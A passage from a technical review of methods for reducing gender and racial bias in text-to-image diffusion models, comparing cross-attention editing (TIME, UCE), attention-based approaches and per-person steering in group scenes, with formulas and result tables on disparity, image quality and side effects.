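The three teams used different measures of gender bias, but when there are only two groups, each measure can be converted exactly to representation disparity. The table reports the results in that form.

| Method | Stable Diffusion version | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | 1.4 | Wu and colleagues | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Calibrated projection | 1.5 | Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.91 |
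| Calibrated projection | 2.1 | Han and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Fair Mapping | 1.5 | Li and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fair Mapping | 1.5 | Han and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| SAE Debias | 1.4 | Wu and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LightFair | 1.5 | Han and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| LightFair | 2.1 | Han and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Although the results share a scale, only rows with the same model and the same testers can be compared directly, because the teams used different occupations, wording and numbers of images. For the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues measured a disparity of 0.89, while Han and colleagues measured 0.73. That gap of 0.16 is as large as the whole improvement that Li and colleagues report for Fair Mapping on occupations.

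The fairest of these comparisons is between Fair Mapping and LightFair on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where LightFair did better. But LightFair is Han and colleagues' own method, and they had to rebuild Fair Mapping from its published description because its code wasn't available. SAE Debias has no direct comparison with either.

Projection gave the least consistent results. It made the skew worse in versions 1.4 and 1.5 but halved it in version 2.1. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern. In their test of version 2.1, projection reduced disparity to 0.53 and their own method, SAE Debias, only to 0.65, although they state that SAE Debias had the lowest skew in every model. Version 2.1 has a different and larger text encoder, and according to Han and colleagues, Chuang and colleagues developed projection on that version. This suggests that a matrix that works with one encoder may not work with another.

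Han and colleagues also measured quality the same way for several methods. In the table, higher scores are better for prompt match and appearance, and lower scores are better for distance from real photographs.

| Version | Method | Prompt match | Appearance | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Unedited | 29.31 | 4.78 | 275 |
| 1.5 | Fair Mapping | 29.30 | 4.34 | 279 |
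| 1.5 | LightFair | 30.57 | 4.79 | 234 |
| 2.1 | Unedited | 29.90 | 5.12 | 259 |
| 2.1 | Calibrated projection | 28.20 | 3.53 | 245 |
| 2.1 | LightFair | 30.82 | 5.14 | 231 |

Projection succeeded in version 2.1 but made the pictures look much worse. LightFair seems to have improved the pictures on every measure, but two of the gains are less impressive than they look. The measure of how well pictures match the prompt relies on CLIP, and LightFair's training pulls text embeddings towards CLIP's embeddings of pictures. The measure of similarity to real photographs uses the balanced FairFace dataset, so a generator can improve its score simply by drawing a more balanced set of people.

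### Prompts that name a gender

In the two-number example, calibration left almost no difference between the male doctor and the female one. The denoiser would then have to use its default even when the prompt named a gender.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wu and colleagues found that calibrated projection removed the user's control over gender, and the denoiser drew men almost every time. When the prompt asked for a woman, 827 of 830 images (99.64%) showed a man. When it asked for a man, only two images were wrong. On neutral prompts, 828 of 830 images showed the more common gender for the occupation. In version 2.1, where projection reduced the skew, 15% of the images meant to show women and 9% of those meant to show men still showed the wrong gender.

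The later methods avoid this in different ways. Fair Mapping's detector is meant to skip the added network when the closest training prompt names a gender, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the detector gets this right. BioPro's captioning version measures how strongly an image's embedding expresses gender and leaves the embedding unchanged if the measurement is above a threshold.

SAE Debias did well on this test in the older models. In version 1.4, errors fell from 12 in 830 to one on prompts that asked for a man, and from two to none on prompts that asked for a woman. These results offer limited reassurance, because an edit that barely changes neutral prompts is unlikely to disrupt explicit ones. In SDXL, where the edit had a larger effect, the unedited model made no errors but the edited model made some.

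LightFair reduced the skew much more, so its results on prompts that specify a gender matter more, but the test was small. Han and colleagues generated 20 images for each of four prompts, two for men and two for women, and all 80 showed the requested gender. Even with no errors in 80 images, the true error rate could be close to 4%. The only occupations in the prompts were doctor (once for each gender) and supermodel (for a woman), so the test doesn't show whether the edited model would still draw a male nurse on request.

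## Stable Diffusion: rewriting the links between words and images

Images often remain unbalanced even with a neutral embedding because the denoiser has its own defaults. Two methods from 2023, TIME and Unified Concept Editing, therefore edit the denoiser's cross-attention weights, which control what each word adds to an image, and leave the text encoder unchanged. They compute the new weights with a formula instead of gradient training, so an edit takes less than a minute.

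### What the key and value matrices do

Each cross-attention layer has two matrices, W_K and W_V, which turn a word's embedding c into a key and a value:

k = W_K c and v = W_V c

For a part of the image with query q, the layer outputs an average of the words' values, weighted by how well their keys match q:

weight of word i = exp(q·kᵢ/√m) ÷ Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√m)

output = Σ (weight of word i) × vᵢ

Here m is the length of a key. A word's key controls where it affects the picture, and its value controls what it adds there. If "doctor" adds masculine features to a face, a new W_V can change those features without changing the embedding for "doctor".

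The keys and values depend only on the text, so one edit to the matrices that produce them applies at every denoising step and with any starting noise. These matrices hold 2.2% of the parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023), which introduced TIME.

### TIME: making one prompt behave like another

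TIME takes a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". The text encoder gives "CEO" a different embedding in the second prompt because "female" comes before it. If cᵢ is the embedding of a word in the source prompt and cᵢ* its embedding in the destination prompt, TIME looks for the new matrix W′ that minimizes

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term makes the plain "CEO" produce the value that "CEO" used to produce after "female". The second term penalizes changes to the matrix, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Writing vᵢ* for Wcᵢ*, the solution is

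W′ = (λW + Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

TIME does the same for the keys. All the layers together take about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

The solution also shows why such an edit spreads. If TIME edits a single word with embedding c, the value of any other word d changes by

(v* − Wc) × (c·d) ÷ (λ + ‖c‖²)

The more the embedding of d overlaps with that of c, the more d moves along with it.

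Orgad and colleagues measured this spread with 104 edits, most of them unrelated to demographics, such as turning dogs green. On the edited prompts, the share of images with the new attribute rose from 10.5% to 88.1%. On prompts for related subjects that should not have changed, such as cats and wolves, the share of correct images fell from 90% to 68%. A standard measure of image quality didn't reflect this damage because it used general captions. The score improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10 (lower is better).

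They then edited 35 occupations one at a time towards the less common gender, searching each time for the λ that gave an even split. Average gender disparity fell from 0.57 to 0.28. The share of women rose from 4% to 35% among CEOs and from 2% to 50% among farmers. But some edits overshot. The share of women fell from 85% to 35% among teachers and rose from 29% to 62% among lawyers. When they edited all the occupations together, disparity fell only to 0.48. Editing one occupation could also shift another. For example, editing "software developer" towards women also produced more female CEOs.

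Adding "male" or "female" to each prompt at random did better, with a disparity of 0.14. TIME's advantage is that the rest of the prompt can still determine the gender. After an edit to "physician", the model drew only women for "a pregnant doctor". Explicit requests for a gender also mostly worked. Edits towards men left the share of women on "a female [occupation]" prompts almost unchanged, at 99.7%. In the corresponding test of edits towards women, accuracy fell from 94% to 88%.

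### Unified Concept Editing: a list of concepts to keep

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, tried to stop edits from spreading. Their method, UCE, replaces TIME's general penalty with a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. If E is the set of concepts to edit and P the set to preserve, UCE minimizes

Σ over E of ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

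Setting the derivative to zero and solving for W′ gives

W′ = (Σ over E of vᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of Wcⱼcⱼᵀ) × (Σ over E of cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ over P of cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in E and P together span the whole embedding space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues also preserve the output for each coordinate axis. If they preserve only the axes, UCE is the same as TIME.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with "doctor" at (1, 0), "teacher" at (0.8, 0.6) and "lecturer" at (0.6, 0.8). The aim is to lower the "male" part of the value for "doctor" by 1, and the penalty on the axes is 0.1. The table gives the change for each word.

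| Word | Role in the edit | TIME | UCE with "teacher" on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Edited | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Teacher | Listed | −0.73 | −0.14 |
| Lecturer | Not listed | −0.55 | +0.19 |

The list protects "teacher" fairly well. "Lecturer" also moves less than before, but in the opposite direction, becoming slightly more male. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room to change one word without disturbing another, but the same arithmetic applies.

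### Adjusting the weights until the samples balance

To reduce bias, UCE does not make "doctor" behave like "female doctor". It adds a measured amount of each attribute to the concept:

v* = W(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₚaₚ)

The a's are embeddings of attribute words such as "male" and "female", or the names of several racial groups. The α's set how much of each to add, and they can be negative.

UCE finds the right α's by trial, because no formula gives them in advance. It generates sample images for each occupation, uses CLIP to count how many show each group, and sets each α in proportion to the group's desired share minus its current share. (The published algorithm subtracts the desired share from the current one, which would make the skew worse unless the step size is negative.) It then applies the edit formula and generates new samples. Once every group is within 5 percentage points of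 its target, the occupation moves from the edit list to the preserve list, which should keep later edits from changing it. UCE repeats this until the edit list is empty.

Each occupation therefore gets its own shift, which avoids the main problem with a single steering vector. The edited model still uses the same value for "doctor" in every picture, and the starting noise determines whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

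### The original results by occupation

Gandikota and colleagues generated 250 images for each of 36 occupations. The table shows gender disparity for some of these occupations and the average for all 36. The fourth column shows results for TIME with UCE's preserve list added.

| Occupation | Unedited | TIME | TIME with list | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Carpenter | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
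| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| CEO | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Developer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Clerk | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Counselor | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 36 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

UCE changed the average split from about 84/16 to 61/39. Part of the gain came from the list, since adding it to TIME lowered TIME's average from 0.44 to 0.31.

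The results also suggest that the preserve list does not work as well as intended. Only 10 of the 36 occupations ended within 5 points of an even split, which corresponds to a disparity of at most 0.10. Counselor, clerk and writer were nearly balanced at the start but became more skewed. Counselor began at about 53/47, so the algorithm should have put it on the preserve list at the first check, unless its sample images were unusual. It still ended at 70/30. This may be because UCE preserves the output for the listed phrase, but the word's embedding changes when it appears in a different prompt.

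The researchers also used CLIP to evaluate both the samples used to set the α's and the final images, so the edit may partly fit CLIP's errors. They showed example images for race but gave no numerical results, because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable.

UCE is still a standard baseline. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it because it needs no retraining and works in any model with linear cross-attention projections. The paper also notes that formula-based edits vary in how well they preserve unrelated features.

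### The house that changed with the man

An edit can also change other things in the same picture. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "face of successful man with his house", and it drew men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. UCE and another method, Interpret Diffusion, produced more Black and Indian men but also changed the materials and style of the houses. Some groups now appeared with poorer or run-down homes, which added a stereotype about wealth.

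This happens because concepts are entangled in the model. It learns a word from all the images paired with it, so the vector for a racial group also encodes the clothes, buildings and settings common in those images. UCE adds a multiple of that whole vector to the edited concept. Gandikota and colleagues had found a similar problem between attributes. Men appeared in 48% of Stable Diffusion's images of "a black person" but 96% of its images of "a native american person", so adding the vector for the second phrase to improve racial balance would probably also increase the share of men.

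Park and colleagues proposed Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), which leaves the original weights unchanged. For each picture, EFA picks an attribute at random, such as "female", and treats it as an extra word in the prompt. A small network predicts how much each part of the image should draw on that word:

output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, s]) × [V, V_a]

QKᵀ/√d contains the usual scores for the words in the prompt, s contains the predicted scores for the attribute, and V_a contains the attribute's values.

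To train the network for "female", the researchers generated pictures of women and used a segmentation tool to outline each person. When the prompt already specified a woman, they penalized any extra attention to "female", since no change was needed. When the prompt specified a man, they trained the network to help the model restore the woman in the picture and penalized any attention outside her outline. The network does not need the outlines after training.

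The test of EFA used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 160 images for each of 36 occupations. The table covers prompts that included a background, such as a carpenter in a workshop. Background similarity compares the area outside the person with the same area in the unedited picture generated from the same noise. Overall similarity compares the whole pictures. Higher is better for both.

| Attribute | Method | Deviation ratio | Background similarity | Overall similarity |
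|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Unedited | 0.71 | – | – |
| Gender | UCE | 0.49 | 16.8 | 0.75 |
| Gender | Interpret Diffusion | 0.31 | 14.0 | 0.62 |
| Gender | EFA | 0.06 | 29.7 | 0.94 |
| Race | Unedited | 0.55 | – | – |
| Race | UCE | 0.41 | 17.8 | 0.80 |
| Race | Interpret Diffusion | 0.23 | 13.7 | 0.58 |
| Race | EFA | 0.06 | 28.6 | 0.96 |

For gender, 0.06 is about what chance would produce with this many images, so EFA removed essentially all of the measurable skew. The background scores use a logarithmic scale on which 10 points mean a tenfold difference in squared error, so in the gender test the squared error in the background was roughly 20 times smaller with EFA than with UCE.

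UCE's gender edit also changed pictures with no people in them. On 14,926 captions of such scenes, the distance from the unedited model's images was 11.65 for UCE and 0.23 for EFA.

These similarity scores measure how much a background changed but not what the change means. Different wallpaper could lower the score as much as a house in disrepair. The outline protects only what lies outside the person, so whether clothing stays the same depends on how precisely the network has learned to target the attribute. Still, EFA kept more of the whole picture than UCE, which suggests that clothing and equipment were usually preserved.

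EFA's second training case teaches the network to draw a woman when the prompt asks for a man. So a developer would need to switch EFA off whenever a user names a gender, and probably also for prompts such as "a pregnant doctor".

### Measuring the overlap between gender and occupation

Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, looked for entanglement in the attention itself. Their method, BiasMap, makes a map of which parts of a picture respond to a word, even if the word wasn't in the prompt. It makes one map for the occupation and another for "gender" or "race", keeps the areas with the strongest response in each, and calculates

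overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in either area

BiasMap can also reduce the overlap. At each denoising step, it calculates how small changes to the half-finished image would affect the overlap, then adjusts the image slightly to reduce it.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 100 pictures of faces for each of 20 occupations. Fair Diffusion, one of the methods they compared, varies the gender or race of the faces by adding instructions.

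| Method | Gender disparity | Gender overlap | Race overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.59 | 0.363 | 0.414 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.411 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.438 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.250 |
| Fair Diffusion with BiasMap | 0.16 | 0.189 | 0.240 |

UCE more than halved gender disparity but barely changed the overlap, while BiasMap did nearly the reverse. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that balanced outputs can hide bias that remains inside the model.

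The paper's own figures give reason to doubt that overlap measures bias. In the unedited model, "journalist" had an overlap of 0.43, although its pictures were split almost evenly between men and women. "Mechanic" had an overlap of only 0.18 but a disparity of 0.88. Across all 20 occupations, the correlation between overlap and disparity is about −0.3, so occupations with more overlap were, if anything, slightly less skewed. Some overlap is also natural in a picture of a face, because the same face has to show both the person's gender and their occupation.

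The maps would be more useful for detecting the kind of entanglement seen in the pictures of houses. A researcher could map "Black" and "house" before and after an edit and check whether the racial term had begun to affect the building. Chakraborty and colleagues compared demographic words only with occupations.

### Pink hats and briefcases

Other words in the prompt have their own associations, so an edit that balances "an assistant" may fail on "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Li, Chang and Chen (2026) tested this in *How Bias Binds*, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 images per occupation. The table shows how far the gender split was from even (0 means balanced), with and without added objects.

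| Method | CEO | CEO with objects | Mechanic | Mechanic with objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Distribution guidance steers a batch of half-finished images towards a target mix. It balanced images of CEOs almost perfectly, but not when the prompt also mentioned an object. FairQueue, which uses learned prompt embeddings, stayed balanced, but its images often lacked signs of the occupation. On prompts that mentioned objects, its average score for matching the prompt was 0.45, compared with 0.63 for the unedited model.

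Objects can increase or reduce the skew. A scarf raised it for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while a briefcase reduced it for secretaries. Color also mattered. The skew for physicians increased when they wore blue hats, perhaps because surgical caps are often blue.

Li and colleagues did not test TIME or UCE, but the tests of EFA suggest that UCE has the same weakness. UCE lowered the gender deviation ratio from 0.71 to 0.34 on simple prompts, but only to 0.49 when the prompts included a background. Gandikota and colleagues also reported that men made up 50% of images for "person" but 88% for "successful person", and nobody could list every such phrase in advance.

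Li and colleagues showed that an edit can remove too much. They removed the "woman" direction from the embeddings of different words in the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat". Editing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone had little effect on gender. Editing the whole phrase "an assistant" or "a pink hat" gave the assistant masculine features. When they edited both phrases, the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it. The "woman" direction also carries the idea of a human being, so removing it from enough words removed the person.

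Their own method removes the gender component from the words' embeddings and adds back a controlled amount during generation, depending on which gender the partly generated image tends toward. Its average score was 0.04 for prompts with and without objects, and its match with prompts that included objects was 0.62, almost the same as the unedited model's. Other associations remained: assistants in pink hats often stood outdoors among trees, and people with briefcases tended to wear suits.

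### Moving one concept and its neighbors

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, argue that editing only the encoder or only the denoiser leaves the two misaligned. Their method, CO-ALIGN, builds a concept graph for each. In the encoder's graph, the link between two concepts is the similarity of their embeddings. In the denoiser's graph, it depends on how much the concepts rely on the same attention heads. CO-ALIGN then trains the encoder and denoiser, one after the other, until "nurse" is as close to "male nurse" as to "female nurse", while keeping "male nurse" and "female nurse" fixed.

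On four occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, CO-ALIGN reduced the gender skew score from 0.564 to 0.032. UCE reduced it only to 0.412, a drop of about a quarter, compared with two-thirds in UCE's original test. CO-ALIGN's pictures also stayed closer to the unedited ones in the gender test, with a similarity of 0.95 compared with 0.79 for UCE. In the race test, UCE's pictures were slightly closer, at 0.93 compared with 0.91, but UCE left much more racial skew.

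A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to side effects. Mansi and colleagues moved two sexual terms closer to "nudity" in both graphs to make nudity easier to delete from the model. Four related terms that they had not trained also moved, by 0.15 to 0.22 in the denoiser's graph. They present this as an advantage, because a later deletion also covers terms that nobody listed.

In an edit meant to reduce bias, the same pull would be a side effect, and it can change the images the model produces. After the change, and before any deletion, the share of "shirtless" images flagged as nude rose from 40% to 60%, although the term was untrained. The share for "attractive female", also untrained, stayed at 26%. The paper reports 500 images per term, but every percentage in its results is an even number, which would be consistent with only 50 images per term. In that case, the rise for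 "shirtless" could just about be chance. The researchers did not check whether balancing "nurse" changes how the model draws midwives or caregivers.

### What a preserve list can protect

A preserve list can protect some concepts that are not on it. The key and value matrices are linear, so an edit that keeps the outputs for "teacher" and "professor" exactly also keeps the output for any embedding that is a weighted sum of theirs. A varied list therefore protects many unlisted concepts, but only if it is long. When Gandikota and colleagues erased the styles of 10 artists, they had to list at least 500 others before the styles of 100 unlisted artists stayed nearly unchanged. A very long list also restricts the edit, because the output for a word can't change if its embedding is a weighted sum of protected ones.

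The changed house is a harder problem because a list protects the outputs for words, not the objects in a picture. If a developer adds "house" to the list, that word keeps its key and value, but the edited word "man" still has a new value, which may include features of the buildings that appeared with a racial group in the training images. The part of the picture that becomes the house can draw on both words, and later layers adjust the parts of the picture to fit each other. The house could therefore still change even with a complete list of words.

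EFA limits where an edit acts, which requires no list of objects. *MIST* (2024) limits which part of the prompt the edit acts through. It edits only how cross-attention responds to the marker that ends the prompt, so that individual words keep their own links to images. This relies on the hypothesis that the marker captures the prompt's overall context.

Both methods still require a developer to name the attributes to balance. Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, avoid this by generating 2,000 images, using an algorithm to sort them into clusters, and steering later batches towards an even spread across those clusters. On faces, this did about as well as UCE. When they measured race, age and gender together, the skew fell from 0.385 to 0.297, compared with 0.314 for UCE, even though UCE had a list of all the attributes.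 For the prompt "a peaceful moment", which has no obvious list of attributes, the number of scenes without people fell from 20 of 32 to 16 of 32, which could easily be chance.

The same kind of sorting could help find side effects. A developer could generate pictures from the same prompts and noise before and after an edit, cluster them together, and look for clusters that had grown or shrunk. A change from brick houses to wooden ones might show up even if nobody had thought to look for it. But Korada and colleagues note that clusters don't always match ideas that people recognize, and a subtle change, such as houses in slightly worse repair, might not form a cluster.

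## FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5: steering people in a group scene

Most of the tests so far counted one person per picture. When a prompt asks for several people, a generator can be balanced overall and still make everyone in each picture look alike.

A generator may also depict people differently in groups than alone. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested two commercial generators with prompts based on software engineering courses. Among people the researchers could label as men or women, 93% of those GPT Image 2 drew alone were men, compared with 53% of those it drew in groups. For Imagen 4, the difference was smaller, at 83% and 76%. An edit tuned on single portraits may therefore be wrong for groups, and the right correction may differ between models.

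### Adding a demographic vector to the prompt

Konovalova and colleagues described two routes for prompts in FLUX.1. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) edits only one of them, the pooled CLIP embedding, which represents the whole prompt. The method encodes a prompt such as "a photo portrait of a doctor" with and without a demographic word, averages the difference over several occupations, and adds the result, scaled by a strength α, to the pooled embedding of a new prompt.

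This is close to the usual method for computing a steering vector, but it compares "female doctor" with "doctor", not with "male doctor". As a result, the vectors for "male" and "female" are not opposites and even point partly in the same direction, perhaps because both words add the idea of a human subject. The researchers therefore computed 14 separate vectors, one for each gender, each of four racial groups, and each combination of the two. For every image, they picked one vector at random according to the mix they wanted, which avoided pushing all the images the same way.

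They averaged over ten occupations because a vector from a single occupation can carry that occupation's associations. A gender vector computed only from "mechanic" left 96% of carpenters male. Occupations also need different steering strengths (α). The model began to draw carpenters as women at an α of about 0.75, but nurses as men only at about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures quickly stopped looking like the occupation.

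For single portraits, the method worked well on most of the four new occupations in the main test. The unedited FLUX.1-Dev drew 99 of 100 mechanics as the same gender. With vectors that combined race and gender, the gender split was no worse than about 57/43, and racial balance also improved greatly. The unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew all flight attendants as one gender, and the method only shifted the split to roughly 88/12. Vectors for gender alone did little for racial balance, as in VILA-U.

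### Why one vector pushes everyone the same way

The pooled embedding has no parts that correspond to particular people. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, explain how it enters the denoiser. A small network combines it with the current time step into a vector y. Each layer then uses y to rescale and shift the tokens s that represent the text and the developing image:

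new s = a(y) × s + b(y)

The scale a and the shift b don't depend on where a token is in the picture. If a prompt asks for three nurses and the edit adds "Black man" to the pooled embedding, the tokens for all three nurses get the same adjustment. Later layers could still draw the nurses differently, but the vector contains no information about which nurse to change. Sambandham and Schön warned that a prompt such as "a team of doctors" could produce people who all belong to one demographic group.

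The pooled embedding also has less influence when the prompt is long. Starodubcev and colleagues set it to zero in FLUX schnell, a faster version of FLUX.1. Pictures from long prompts hardly changed, while those from short prompts changed more. In another model, HiDream-Fast, removing it had no effect with either kind of prompt. The same researchers could still change hair length or the style of a car by pushing the embedding instead of removing it. But a vector that works on "a photo of 3 nurses" may have less effect on a paragraph-long prompt about the ward.

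### Measuring diversity within an image

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Sambandham and Schön, October 2026) presents a benchmark for group scenes. It covers 30 occupations, five prompt wordings, groups of two, three and four people, and ten random starting points for each combination. That gives 4,500 images per method on each of two models, FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The researchers computed the vectors from a separate list of ten occupations, although "librarian" appears in both lists.

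They measure within-image diversity with entropy, which is higher when people are spread more evenly across groups. There are eight groups, one for each combination of four races and two genders. If an image has n faces and p_g is the share of them in group g, the score is

H = −Σ p_g log p_g ÷ log(min(n, 8))

If two people belong to different groups, each group has a share of ½. The sum is then log 2, and dividing it by log 2 gives a score of 1. If both people belong to the same group, that group's share is 1, and since log 1 is zero, the score is 0. A scene with three people, two of whom share a group, has a score of 0.58.

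The score counts all differences between groups equally, so a picture of a white man and a white woman scores 1, just like a picture of a white man and a Black woman. A high score doesn't guarantee racial variety. A score of 1 also isn't a sensible target for every picture, because people chosen at random sometimes belong to the same group. If a generator chose each person's group independently, with all eight equally likely, it would average about 0.85 on this benchmark.

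The benchmark also reports the deviation ratio for race and gender across all the images, where 0 means equal shares. The table shows the main results, with prompt match measured by CLIP score (higher is better). The last method for each model, spatially gated steering, is the researchers' own alternative, which steers each person separately.

| Model | Method | Within-image diversity | Racial deviation | Gender deviation | Prompt match |
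|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Dev | Unedited | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 | 0.321 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Embedding arithmetic | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 | 0.236 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | FairImagen | 0.534 | 0.744 | 0.574 | 0.320 |
| FLUX.1-Dev | Spatially gated steering | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 | 0.318 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Unedited | 0.549 | 0.615 | 0.367 | 0.325 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Embedding arithmetic | 0.319 | 0.069 | 0.303 | 0.323 |
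| SD 3.5 Large | FairImagen | 0.539 | 0.385 | 0.293 | 0.319 |
| SD 3.5 Large | Spatially gated steering | 0.832 | 0.306 | 0.233 | 0.324 |

On FLUX, embedding arithmetic reduced racial deviation from 0.748 to 0.079, but the people in each picture became more alike, and within-image diversity fell from 0.524 to 0.285. The same thing happened on Stable Diffusion 3.5. An audit that only pooled counts across thousands of pictures would miss this, because the racial groups would appear in similar numbers overall even if a single picture of four nurses often showed four people from the same group.

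### Side effects that depend on the model

Embedding arithmetic had similar effects on race in the two models, but it reduced prompt match much more on FLUX (from 0.321 to 0.236) than on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (from 0.325 to 0.323). Other edits in the benchmark changed this score by less than 0.01. A separate score for the images' appearance rose on both models, so someone who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

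Sambandham and Schön don't explain the difference. The edit may have been too strong for FLUX. Starodubcev and colleagues found that pushing too hard through the pooled embedding can make a model neglect the prompt. FLUX's pooled embedding has 768 numbers from one CLIP encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3.5's has 2,048 from two, so the same α may not affect both equally strongly. The benchmark doesn't report the strength used for embedding arithmetic.

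FairImagen also behaved differently on the two models. It barely changed racial deviation on FLUX, from 0.748 to 0.744, but cut it from 0.615 to 0.385 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The text of the benchmark paper incorrectly groups it with methods that stayed close to the unedited model on both. The same description is wrong for SDID and RespoDiff, which edit the denoiser's activations. They left gender deviation nearly unchanged on FLUX but raised it from 0.367 to about 0.46 on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

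The FairImagen result needs some care, because the benchmark tested a reduced version. In the original, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, combine a projection with a random push. They first collect prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and average the embeddings for each group. The projection keeps the directions that carry most of the meaning of the prompts and removes those along which the group averages differ. Fu and colleagues apply it to the pooled embedding and to the embedding of every token. They then add a push towards a group to the pooled embedding:

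e′ = Pe + εδν

Here e is the original pooled embedding, P is the projection, ν is the group's direction, and ε sets the overall strength. The size of the push, δ, comes from how far real prompts about that group lie along its direction. A male firefighter had a beard with the push, but was clean-shaven and rather neutral without it.

In the FairImagen paper's test on 100 occupations, the method reduced gender deviation from 0.83 to 0.44. Adding the gender to each prompt by hand did better, at 0.27. Much of FairImagen's improvement seems to come from the push along the group directions. In a comparison of different kinds of noise, pushes along those directions gave a deviation of 0.55, while noise in random directions gave 0.83.

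Sambandham and Schön applied the projection only to the pooled embedding, not to the tokens, and their description of the experiment doesn't include the push. Their near-zero result on FLUX is therefore weak evidence of how the full method would perform there. They also state that FairImagen was built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but Fu and colleagues describe running it on a Stable Diffusion 3 pipeline.

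### Steering each person separately

Spatially gated steering uses the same vectors as embedding arithmetic but applies a different one to each person in the image. The people aren't there yet when generation starts, so the method has to find them as the image forms.

FLUX takes 21 denoising steps in this test. The first four run as usual, and by then the positions of the people are roughly set. The method reads the denoiser's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each part of the image draws on every other part. Parts of the same person tend to draw on each other. A small network with 1.2 million parameters uses these maps to outline each person on a 32-by-32 grid. The researchers trained it on 1,440 generated group pictures, using outlines from SAM2, an existing segmentation tool.

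Each person then gets one of the eight groups at random. For the next six steps, the denoiser runs once with the original prompt and once more for each person, with that person's vector added to the pooled embedding. The method compares each steered prediction with the original one and keeps the difference only inside that person's outline:

v = v₀ + λ × Σ Mᵢ(vᵢ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the prediction for the original prompt and vᵢ is the prediction with person i's vector. The mask Mᵢ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and λ sets the strength, which was 4 in the main test. Suppose the method assigns "Black man" to the left of two nurses and "Asian woman" to the right. Each nurse's part of the image gets four times the change that the assigned description would make there. Outside both outlines, v equals v₀. After the tenth step, the model finishes the picture without further steering.

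The chosen timing is a compromise. When steering started after two steps, the outlines were unreliable and the backgrounds changed more. Too little of the picture could still change if steering started after six steps, and when it ran from then until after step ten, only 48% of people had the assigned race, compared with 71% for the chosen timing.

### What changed in the groups

Within-image diversity rose from 0.524 to 0.794 on FLUX and from 0.549 to 0.832 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, close to the 0.85 expected from independent random choices. It rose for all 30 occupations on FLUX. Prompt match stayed within 0.003 of the unedited score on both models.

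Accuracy fell as groups got larger. In a test on 445 FLUX images, 84% of people in pairs had the assigned race, compared with 72% in groups of three and 64% in groups of four. For gender, the figures were 90%, 81% and 72%. When the researchers used outlines made by running SAM2 on the finished, unedited versions of the same pictures, racial accuracy in groups of four rose to 70%, so poor outlines explain only part of the problem.

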